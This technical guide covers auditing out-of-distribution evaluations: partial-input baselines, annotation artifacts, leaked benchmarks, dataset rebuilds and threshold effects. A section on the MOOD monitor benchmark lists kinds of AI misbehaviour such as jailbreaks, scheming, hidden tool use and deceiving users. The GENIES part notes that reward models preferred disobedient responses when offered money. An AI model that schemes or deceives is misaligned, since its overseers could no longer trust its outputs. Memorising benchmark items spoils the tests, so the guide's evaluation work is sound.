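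A classifier that separates training from test data is one kind of provenance classifier, a model trained to predict which dataset, author or period an item came from. These classifiers are more useful for other purposes:

- They can expose a test that is not OOD. If a good classifier gets an AUC near 0.5, the test set may be little different from a random split. The developer should run this check separately on each label, because a different share of harmful items could otherwise give the datasets away.
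- They can show that a cue is available in the training data. Fomin's dataset classifier did this for malicious prompts, where recognising the dataset often revealed the label.
- They can help trace a cue into the test data. The developer trains a classifier to recognise the training sources, assigns each test item to the source it most resembles, and guesses that source's most common label. If the guesses beat chance, the resemblance predicts the label. It may still be legitimate, because sources differ in task content as well as style.

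### How to run a partial-input baseline

A partial-input baseline tests for a shared cue more directly. It is a model given only information that should not be enough to do the task, such as an item's length, punctuation or metadata, or one half of a two-part input.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The developer chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a new model on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. A new model is necessary because a model trained on complete items might fail on reduced ones only because they differ from its training data.

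The score to beat is chance, which for accuracy means always giving the most common label. For an OOD test, it helps to score the baseline on unused items from the training sources too:

| Unused items from the training sources | OOD test set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | The datasets share a cue |
| Above chance | Near chance | The cue exists in training but does not help on the test |
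| Above chance | Below chance | The cue points the wrong way in the test |
| Near chance | Near chance | This baseline found no cue |

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on length alone, and it learns to call long requests harmful. The OOD test set has 400 requests, half of them harmful:

| | Long (predicted harmful) | Short (predicted harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 130 | 70 |
| Harmless | 80 | 120 |

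The baseline is right on 130 + 120 = 250 of the 400 requests, or 62.5%. The standard error is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 400), about 2.4 points, so the 95% interval is 57.8%–67.2%. If 20 people wrote 20 requests each and the correlation within a writer's requests is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the interval widens to 54.4%–70.6%. Both intervals exclude 50%, so length is a shared cue.

Now suppose the full model, which reads the whole request, is right on 360 of the 400:

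| | Full model right | Full model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right (250) | 240 | 10 |
| Baseline wrong (150) | 120 | 30 |

The full model scores 90%, 27.5 points more than the baseline. But neither this gap nor the baseline's 12.5-point lead over chance measures inflation, because the full model might have got the same requests right without using length. The second row is more informative because length points to the wrong answer on all 150 of its requests. A model that used only length would get none of them right, but the full model gets 80%. Xu and Gao (2026) call this 80% the residual accuracy in *Auditing Failure Attribution*.

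Xu and Gao's results show why the overall scores are not enough. They studied benchmarks in which a language model, called a judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to identify the step that caused the failure. On one of these, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word-count classifier that saw only one step at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of these were the same failures. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier got wrong, a residual accuracy of 56.8%. The equal scores therefore did not mean that GPT-4.1 was using the same information as the classifier.

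A cue can also come from the rule that labellers follow. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests predictors that are given only the position of each step. On τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, replaying the runs verified a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the step was labelled by convention, which position-only predictors could exploit. Their best score fell to nearly random when the test included only failures with a verified step.

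### Hypothesis-only baselines

Partial-input baselines became well known through natural language inference, the task behind SNLI and MNLI. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The hypothesis alone should seldom be enough to determine the label, but in 2018 several groups independently trained models on only the hypotheses and found that these models often predicted it correctly.

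Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reported these accuracies:

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The last row is an OOD test, and the baseline kept more than 90% of its lead over chance. The new texts came from other genres, but workers had written the hypotheses by the same method, one for each label, and many took the same shortcuts. They contradicted a premise by adding "no" or "nobody", and made a sentence neutral by adding a purpose or cause. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens, counting punctuation, were neutral. Some habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence.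 Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of the entailment label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested the baseline on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI, the only two datasets in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In the other eight, programs created the pairs or people only judged them. Four of these showed no gain and three showed gains of less than seven points. The gain was larger on the eighth, SPR, which a program had generated from templates. The baseline reached 86.6% on it, higher than the best published result for a full model (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues therefore saw no general trend by construction method, and two datasets of written hypotheses are too few to establish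 one.

A score above chance is not always a problem. For example, one dataset included the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A model that has learned some biology could reasonably predict from the hypothesis alone that the accompanying science text supports it. The developer has to decide beforehand whether using such knowledge is part of the task.

### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

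Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a corpus that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the label coincides with the publisher.

An ordinary word-based classifier was right on 99.1% of 7,766 test articles. It misclassified 24 real articles as fake and 44 fake ones as real. Its F1 was 0.9905, with a 95% interval from 0.9883 to 0.9928. The interval covers only sampling error, so it can't show whether the classifier relied on a cue that the training and test data share. To check the code, Verma shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, which gave an AUC of 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out shared cues, because shuffling also destroys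 any link between cues and labels.

A baseline that used only the subject field got an F1 of 1.000, because real articles had two subject values and fake ones had six others.

Verma next removed the subject field, the Reuters name and duplicate articles. The Reuters name had appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles had copies in the training data. After these removals, the F1 of a simple probe fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the most weight lowered it to 0.926. As with Fomin's attempt to delete shortcut features, removing the most obvious cues left plenty of information for the probe to use. Many of the most heavily weighted words reflected publishing style, such as "said" and weekday names for Reuters, and "video" and "featured image" for the fake outlets.

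Verma also trained classifiers for three OOD tests. The table compares their AUCs with those on a random split:

| Test data | Word-based classifier | DistilBERT, a small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later articles | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Articles on other subjects | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |
| LIAR, a separate dataset of political statements | 0.5617 | 0.5691 |

In the tests on later articles and on other subjects, every real article still came from Reuters, so the publisher's style could still predict the label, and the scores stayed high. On LIAR, where Reuters style no longer marked the true items, both classifiers were close to chance. However, LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so some of the drop may come from the change in length and format, as Verma acknowledges.

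The developer would not have detected this problem with an ordinary validation set. When Verma held out subjects, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects and 0.259 on test articles from the held-out subjects. A poor cut-off and a lower share of fake articles caused part of this drop. With the share of fake articles restored, its F1 was still 0.689, compared with 0.943 for the simpler classifier.

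### The MOOD leakage audit

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark for monitors, which are systems that flag unsafe behaviour by language models. MOOD has a restricted training set and seven test sets, each containing a kind of misbehaviour that the training set was supposed to lack. An eighth test set contains harmless conversations in Swahili.

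To check the separation, they wrote rules that define each test set. A conversation counts as "insecure code", for example, if the user asks about writing code and the assistant produces code that is malicious or has a security flaw. A language model then judged whether samples of the training and test conversations met the rules. The training data have two parts, labelled conversations for teaching the monitor what is unsafe and general examples of following instructions. The table gives the share of each that matched:

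| Test set | Test set itself | Labelled conversations | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 92.8% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get around safety training) | 98.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 99.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Hidden tool use | 100.0% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Insecure code | 99.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Scheming | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
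| Extreme sycophancy | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge. However, in the three mistakes they print, the judge made the opposite error and failed to match a conversation from the test set. If 4.0% of the 533,620 general examples really were jailbreaks, the training set would contain about 21,000 of them. Labelling a sample of the matches by hand would show roughly how many are real.

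The audit also compared the lengths and reading levels of the training and test conversations. The distributions overlapped a great deal, so neither measure easily identifies a conversation as OOD. However, this overlap does not rule out a cue that both datasets share. Even if the overall distributions matched perfectly, unsafe conversations could be longer than safe ones in both datasets.

A partial-input baseline could fill this gap. The developer would train a classifier on length alone to separate safe from unsafe training conversations, then test it on each kind of misbehaviour. All the conversations in these seven test sets are unsafe, so the developer would also need safe ones for comparison, preferably made by the same method.

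### When a baseline finds nothing

A baseline near chance does not prove that the data are free of cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrate this with an artificial dataset that adds one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
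| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

If all nine combinations are equally common, each code word appears equally often with every label, so a baseline given only one code word can't beat chance. A model given both can still get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber looked for a similar cue in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for a model given the whole premise. In one case, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" was a contradiction, and adding the word "camera" was enough to correct the model's answer. Similar training examples had children smiling at cameras. The researchers consider the extra word useless to a human, which is debatable because it gives some information about the scene. The experiment still shows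 that a hypothesis-only baseline can miss patterns involving both the premise and the hypothesis.

A dataset built to defeat such baselines can still contain shared cues. SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, then solved it easily. A developer should therefore test several kinds of partial input, including combinations, with a model about as capable as the one under test. The developer should then report which inputs and models they tried, rather than claim that the data contain no cues.

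### Does the full model use the cue?

A successful baseline proves that a cue is available, but the full model may not depend on it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in language inference data, says that above-chance baselines suggest that models learn to exploit cues. As evidence of this, Gururangan and colleagues reported that one full model was right on 93.4% of the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only baseline solved and 72.7% of those it did not. But the items the baseline missed may also be harder for other reasons. To separate the two explanations, the developer has to change the cue.

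#### Balancing

Balancing makes a cue equally common with each label. In the example of the 400 requests, the developer could keep 80 long and 70 short requests of each label. This would discard a quarter of the items and lower the length baseline to 50%. The full model was right on 96% of the requests where length predicted the correct label and 80% of those where it predicted the wrong one. If these rates hold, the model would score 88% on the balanced set, only two points less than before.

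Balancing a cue across labels is safer than deleting every item that has it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes all contradictions containing "no", the word will appear mostly with the other two labels and become a new cue. They suggest balancing instead, though they did not test it. Balancing one cue can leave others in place, so the developer should repeat the baselines afterwards.

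#### Editing the cue and keeping the label

Editing compares two versions of the same item, which holds most of its difficulty constant. Xu and Gao used this method on ALFAgent, a set of 311 agent runs in which the benchmark's creators had inserted an error into one step. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after that step in 310 runs, so choosing the last step with reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

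Xu and Gao moved this cue by adding plausible reasoning to all the later steps, without moving the error. They compared judges that had no training on the benchmark with judges fine-tuned on its labels:

| Judge | Accuracy on the original runs | Points lost after moving the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no fine-tuning | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no fine-tuning | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
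| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |

A classifier that could not see where the reasoning stopped lost 9.0 points, so the added text probably explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses. Every judge could see where the reasoning stopped, but only the fine-tuned ones depended heavily on that cue. Yet few of their answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, so a developer who counted only how often answers followed the cue would have missed the dependence. Developers therefore need to measure the change in accuracy as well.

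Edits meant to remove a cue also need to be checked. Another cue on ALFAgent was the wording of the faulty step, so Xu and Gao had a language model paraphrase it. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed, but a classifier trained on the original wording still found the faulty step in 273 of 285 runs. Because the cue mostly survived the paraphrase, the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 did not rely on the cue.

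#### Reversing the cue

A reversal test keeps the cue but changes the correct answer. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote premises and left the hypotheses unchanged. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had the girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise had her riding it through the Sahara, so the label changed from contradiction to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain cues.

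A full model trained on ordinary SNLI had these accuracies on 300 edited items, 50 for each change of label:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The full model's average accuracy on the edited items is 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A model given only the hypotheses would have kept its original answers, so it would have been wrong on every item it had previously got right. The full model therefore uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that it does not rely too much on cues, and describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%. But its accuracy was 42% on the 50 items changed from neutral to entailment, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The model may have relied on cues instead of the premise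 on those items, or the edited pairs may have been harder.

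## Telling a harder test set from a failure to generalise

Models usually score lower on an independent test set than on held-out items from their training sources. This drop has at least five possible explanations, and several can apply at once, so it does not prove that a model generalises poorly.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Lost cues: the new test lacks a cue that raised the old score | Balance or remove the cue in the old test and see how far the score there falls |
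| Harder items | Train a reference model on data like the new test, and have people solve items from both tests |
| A different definition of the label | Have the same people label a mixture of old and new items without telling them which is which |
| A different base rate (share of positive items) or an unsuitable threshold | Compare AUCs, then recalculate accuracy with the old base rate and a new cut-off |
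| A real failure to generalise | Rule out the others, then add some new items to the training data and see whether the score on the rest rises, as in Geva and colleagues' augmentation test |

Lost cues and a real failure to generalise are easy to confuse because in both cases the old score poorly predicts the new one. In the first section's example, the classifier's score fell from 94% to 70% only because stock openings had inflated the first score. Its rule for identifying harm was equally accurate in both tests. If it had scored 60% on equally difficult requests without stock openings, the rule's own accuracy would have fallen by ten points.

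Even when a cue has disappeared, its absence may not explain the whole drop. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) studies detectors that flag images unlike their training data, and compares fitting them with and without examples from the dataset used for testing. The advantage of including that dataset shrank as more of the other datasets were added, and was still shrinking when there were none left to add. Some of the loss from holding out a dataset may therefore come from fitting on too few others.

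### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers had tuned models on the original test images for almost ten years, which might have inflated the models' scores. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk instructions that closely matched the original ones.

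Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues divided the change in error into three parts:

- Sampling error, because the new images are a random sample. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin is at most about one point.
- Adaptivity, the benefit of having tuned models on the old test images.
- The distribution gap, a systematic difference between the old and new images.

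If adaptivity were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had tuned them on the same images for longer. Instead, the models stayed in almost the same order, and the better ones lost slightly less. The results for ImageNet fit the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so a model with 60% on the old test would be expected to get 46.4% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause, though they could not rule out a form of adaptivity that costs every model about the same.

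They then showed how much the selection of images matters. Each worker saw a grid of images and picked those that belonged to a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
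| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most frequently selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original images had an average frequency of 0.71. All three new sets were correctly labelled, yet accuracy differed between them by about 14 points. That is roughly the range of accuracy across all the neural networks in the study newer than AlexNet (2012).

A test set may be harder only for models. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for models. If people find two tests equally easy, a model's lower score on one is better evidence of a weakness in the model.

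### How noisy selection made the new images harder

The first rule in the table was meant to make the old and new images equally difficult. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it did not, because about ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency.

They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. The kept coins appear to match the trick coins, but in the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

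The Flickr candidates were like the fair coins. ImageNet's creators had already removed images that few workers selected, while the new pool still contained many of them. A high measured frequency for a candidate was therefore more likely to be luck than the same frequency for an ImageNet image. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the share of the new set that has the intended mix of frequencies is

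n / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies among the candidates. The rest of the set has the same mix as the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a share of 71% and forty give 91%. No finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

To measure the real effect, they showed workers old and new images together and collected 40 judgements of each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were in fact less recognisable. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would have been if the true frequencies had matched:

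| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweight the new images using the 40 judgements | 5.7 |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one judgement at a time (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The correction also lowered the slope of the line relating old and new accuracy from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The corrected slope is therefore only weak evidence that better models lose less accuracy on new images, but it is still no evidence that later models had overfitted more.

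The workers in the second study were better paid and needed a record of approved work, which probably explains why both averages were higher. But the bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the selection with five of the original judgements per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

A developer who selects new items to match the difficulty of old ones should then have new judges measure the difficulty of both sets again. Reusing the judgements that guided the selection will make the sets look matched even when they are not.

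### When the label means something else

A change in labelling standards may explain part of the remaining 3.6 points. Many ImageNet classes have no exact definition, and workers several years later may have judged them slightly differently. Engstrom and colleagues point out that workers in both periods had accepted the original images, but only the later workers had accepted the new ones.

A small disagreement about labels can noticeably lower a score. Suppose there are two labels, a model agrees with the old standard on a share a of the items, and the old and new standards disagree on a share d. If the disagreements are unrelated to the model's errors, its accuracy under the new standard is

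a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

For a = 90% and d = 8%, accuracy falls to 83.6%, although the model applies the old standard as accurately as before. To estimate d, the developer can have people apply both standards to the same sample. If one standard matches the stated task better, the developer should correct the labels that violate it before rescoring the model.

### A newly written copy of GSM8k

Rebuilding a test can also show whether a language model has memorised it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates the widely used benchmark GSM8k. People wrote the problems without help from language models, using three GSM8k problems as examples each time. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and they discarded any problem where the two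 answers differed. They also matched the new problems to GSM8k in number of solution steps and size of answer.

They tested whether the new problems were harder in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked the new one 21.83% of the time in 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference could be due to chance.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems, and in the same exercise with GSM1k the average was 4.36.
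- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which Zhang and colleagues chose as models unlikely to have trained on GSM8k, had similar scores on both sets.

The timed exercise cannot detect small differences in difficulty. If the two averages are independent, the 95% margin for the difference between them is about ±0.8 problems, so GSM1k could still be somewhat harder. The results from the two older models are also weak evidence, because these models probably solve too few problems in either set to reveal a difference. One of the control benchmarks in the Olmo 3 study had the same limitation.

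The pattern across newer models is more convincing. Some, including most of the Phi and Mistral models, scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing and several Claude models improved. Harder problems alone would probably have lowered scores for all model families with similar GSM8k scores, not just some of them.

Memorisation seems to explain only part of the drop in accuracy from GSM8k to GSM1k. Models that gave GSM8k's test problems a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the abstract gives this as the squared correlation). But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops even though it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models lost little despite giving those problems a high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers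 trained on similar problems or chose the version of their model that scored best on GSM8k.

The models whose accuracy dropped most could still solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems. GSM1k deliberately matches GSM8k's style and format, so a small drop is only weak evidence that a model can solve other kinds of mathematical problem.

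#### Repeated rebuilding and zero credit

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025. Once a rewritten test is public, it can enter training data. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a series of private benchmarks that avoids this by building each release afresh from six months of recent research papers in eight subjects. The 2024b, 2025a and 2026a releases all use the same procedure, which turns passages into questions in which a model must put text in order, fill a gap or predict what comes next.

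Using the same procedure makes the releases more comparable, but their difficulty may still change with the papers. A developer can check for this by testing a model whose training ended before the earliest papers appeared. If the model does worse on the newer release, harder questions are a plausible cause, although some of the drop could occur because the model's older knowledge is less useful for recent papers.

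Developers who don't have a new test can score items known to have leaked as zero. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were missing from their input. The study covered 20 benchmarks, and scoring the leaked items as zero substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

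Giving zero credit for leaked items can overcorrect, because a model might have solved some of them without having seen them. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 items have leaked, and a model gets all 200 right, along with 600 of the other 800. It scores 80% on the full test, 60% with zero credit for leaked items, and 75% on the other items alone. The 75% is the best estimate of its score without the leak only if the leaked and other items are equally difficult and the leak did not help with the others.

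### Working out what score is attainable

None of these checks gives the score that a model could reach on the new test if it had learned the task from suitable data. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, estimate this directly. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. For each pair of source and target datasets, they measured three accuracies on the target:

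- S is the accuracy after training on the source data.
- T is the accuracy after training on target data, using the best of several methods. It serves as the attainable score.
- Z is the accuracy of simply choosing the response with the lower perplexity, before any fine-tuning.

Their measure of transfer, called elicitation, is S / T. Differential elicitation, (S − Z) / T, measures how much the source training added.

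Suppose a harmful-request classifier scores 94% on unused items from its training sources and 75% on each of two new tests. Half the requests in every test are harmful, and the untrained baseline scores 65% on both new tests.

| | Forum posts | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the source (S) | 75% | 75% |
| Trained on the target (T) | 80% | 95% |
| Elicitation, S / T | 94% | 79% |
| Differential elicitation, (S − Z) / T | 13% | 11% |
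| Share of the attainable gain over guessing, (S − 50%) / (T − 50%) | 83% | 56% |

The forum posts are hard even for a classifier trained on them, and that difficulty accounts for 14 of the 19 points lost. On emails, a classifier trained on the right data can score above the original 94%, so the 75% score reflects poor transfer rather than a harder test set.

The last row is not from Clymer and colleagues, but it corrects for guessing, which elicitation does not. A classifier that guessed at random on emails would have an elicitation of 50 / 95, or 53%. In one of Clymer and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on Python programming problems scored 84% on questions about US history. They report an elicitation of 87%, which implies an attainable score of about 97%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model achieved about 73% of the possible gain over guessing.

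The attainable score can be inflated. In some target datasets, which test whether a model flatters users, the correct answer always went with particular prompts, so a model trained on them could learn the prompts instead of the task. Clymer and colleagues calculated T on separate versions without these cues. They also limited the target training data to 650 examples, because more training might teach the model new skills rather than reveal what it could already do. A developer can further reduce the effect of such cues by training the reference model on some of the target's authors and templates and testing it on others.

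A high share of the attainable score doesn't prove that the model learned the intended task. Clymer and colleagues' reward models did well on many targets that looked very different from the source, but often failed on examples designed to distinguish instruction-following from similar behaviour. For instance, they preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across all 69 pairs of datasets, the source-trained model agreed with the low-perplexity baseline on 70% of the examples but was right on only 66%. This suggests that the models relied on a cue shared by source and target, though a further test gave only weak support for perplexity itself as the cue.

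For the GENIES benchmark, Clymer and colleagues chose 15 pairs on which ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly. Average differential elicitation was 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 12% for the best method. It would have been about 48% if every model had reached the attainable score. Readers could not have told from S alone how much of this loss was avoidable.

### Thresholds and base rates

A classifier can rank new items as well as before and still lose accuracy because its cut-off no longer suits them. Suppose its scores for harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed, with means of 0 and 2 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 for each. The developer flags any request that scores above 1.5 to limit false alarms.

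| Test set | Share harmful | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests passed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 50% | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% | 0.921 |
| Fewer harmful requests | 10% | 69.1% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 0.921 |
| More harmful requests | 90% | 69.1% | 93.3% | 71.6% | 0.921 |
| All scores lower by 1 | 50% | 30.9% | 99.4% | 65.1% | 0.921 |

The AUC is the same in every row because changing the base rate or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't affect how harmful requests rank against harmless ones. Accuracy, however, varies from 65.1% to 90.9%. A program that passed every request would score 90% on the second row's test, so the higher accuracy there isn't evidence of improvement.

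To remove the effect of the base rate, the developer can calculate accuracy as if the old base rate still applied:

p × (share of positives identified) + (1 − p) × (share of negatives identified)

where p is the share of positives in the old test. In the second and third rows this gives 81.2% again, so the base rate explains the whole change. In the last row it changes nothing, because the base rate was already 50%. Lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.5 restores the original accuracy there. The developer should choose the new cut-off on a separate sample of target items.

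A classifier that needs a new cut-off has still failed in one respect if users will have no labelled examples to set it. Developers should report accuracy with both the original and the adjusted cut-off. An unchanged AUC does not rule out lost cues or harder items, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Calibration is another check. Clymer and colleagues sorted predictions into five ranges by the model's stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each range with the share of correct answers. On the GENIES targets, the root-mean-square difference was 0.37 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.30 for the method that transferred best. With errors this large, a cut-off chosen on the source data could be far from the best one for the target.

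### Averages that hide failures

An average score can also hide a failure to generalise. In the ImageNet study, models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones, and many other OOD benchmarks show the same pattern. Researchers have often taken this pattern to suggest that cues that help in training but hurt elsewhere are uncommon.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching OOD test sets for subsets on which the pattern reverses. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which test items each model got right. They then used a program called OODSelect to choose a fixed number of items on which the models that scored best on their training distribution did as badly as possible relative to the others. They checked each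 subset with models not used to choose it, so the reversal could not be due only to quirks of the first group.

The largest such subset found was in a dataset of chest X-rays. Models trained on data from four other collections classified whether each image showed any medical finding. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the training distribution and their accuracy on the test was 0.86. Over the subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60. The share of images with no finding was almost the same (38% overall and 39% in the subset), so a different base rate is unlikely to explain the change in correlation.

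Most of a test set can show a negative correlation while the whole shows a positive one. Suppose one model scores two points lower than another on 77% of the items and 15 points higher on the rest. Its overall score is then about 1.9 points higher (0.23 × 15 − 0.77 × 2). A correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large, so −0.60 alone does not show that the better models lost much accuracy on the subset.

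These subsets varied widely in size. A subset with a clearly negative correlation covered about half the items in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, but only 6% of the items in PACS.

General difficulty does not explain the reversals. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the items that most models got wrong, the correlation was close to zero instead of negative. Items that are simply hard should cause errors in good and bad models alike, whereas a misleading cue causes more errors in the models that have learned it best. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used to choose the subset and those used to check it had different architectures.

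These results are good evidence that the models share systematic weaknesses, but they do not identify the cue. Salaudeen and colleagues compared the X-ray subset with patient records and found that a category of lung-lining conditions was more common there (68% compared with 61% overall). Most of the other datasets had no such records, and using language models to describe the subsets gave inconsistent results.

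The method also requires up to 4,200 models for one dataset. Developers without enough compute for this can use the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues published, or compare a new model with its predecessor on each author, template and period in the provenance record. If the overall score rises but the score on one author, template or period falls, the developer can repeat the checks for lost cues, difficulty, labels and thresholds on that group alone.

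## Judging claims of independent evaluation in alignment training

Developers use alignment training to make language models honest, careful and open to correction in every situation, but they can train on only some situations. They use out-of-distribution (OOD) tests to check whether the good behaviour extends to others. These tests are hard to keep independent because the company that trains a model may also write many of the tests and supply the models that grade the answers.

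### Training on beneficial traits

In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues make an unusually broad claim of this kind. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model to show traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). In RL, a model writes responses and training reinforces the ones that a grader scores highly.

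To create the training data, a language model wrote realistic conversations that each involved a difficult choice. Each conversation was based on a description of one of fifteen traits and on one of twelve subject areas, such as health, law or engineering, and came with criteria for a good response. In one example, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit, but the change would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The criteria favour the least risky plan.

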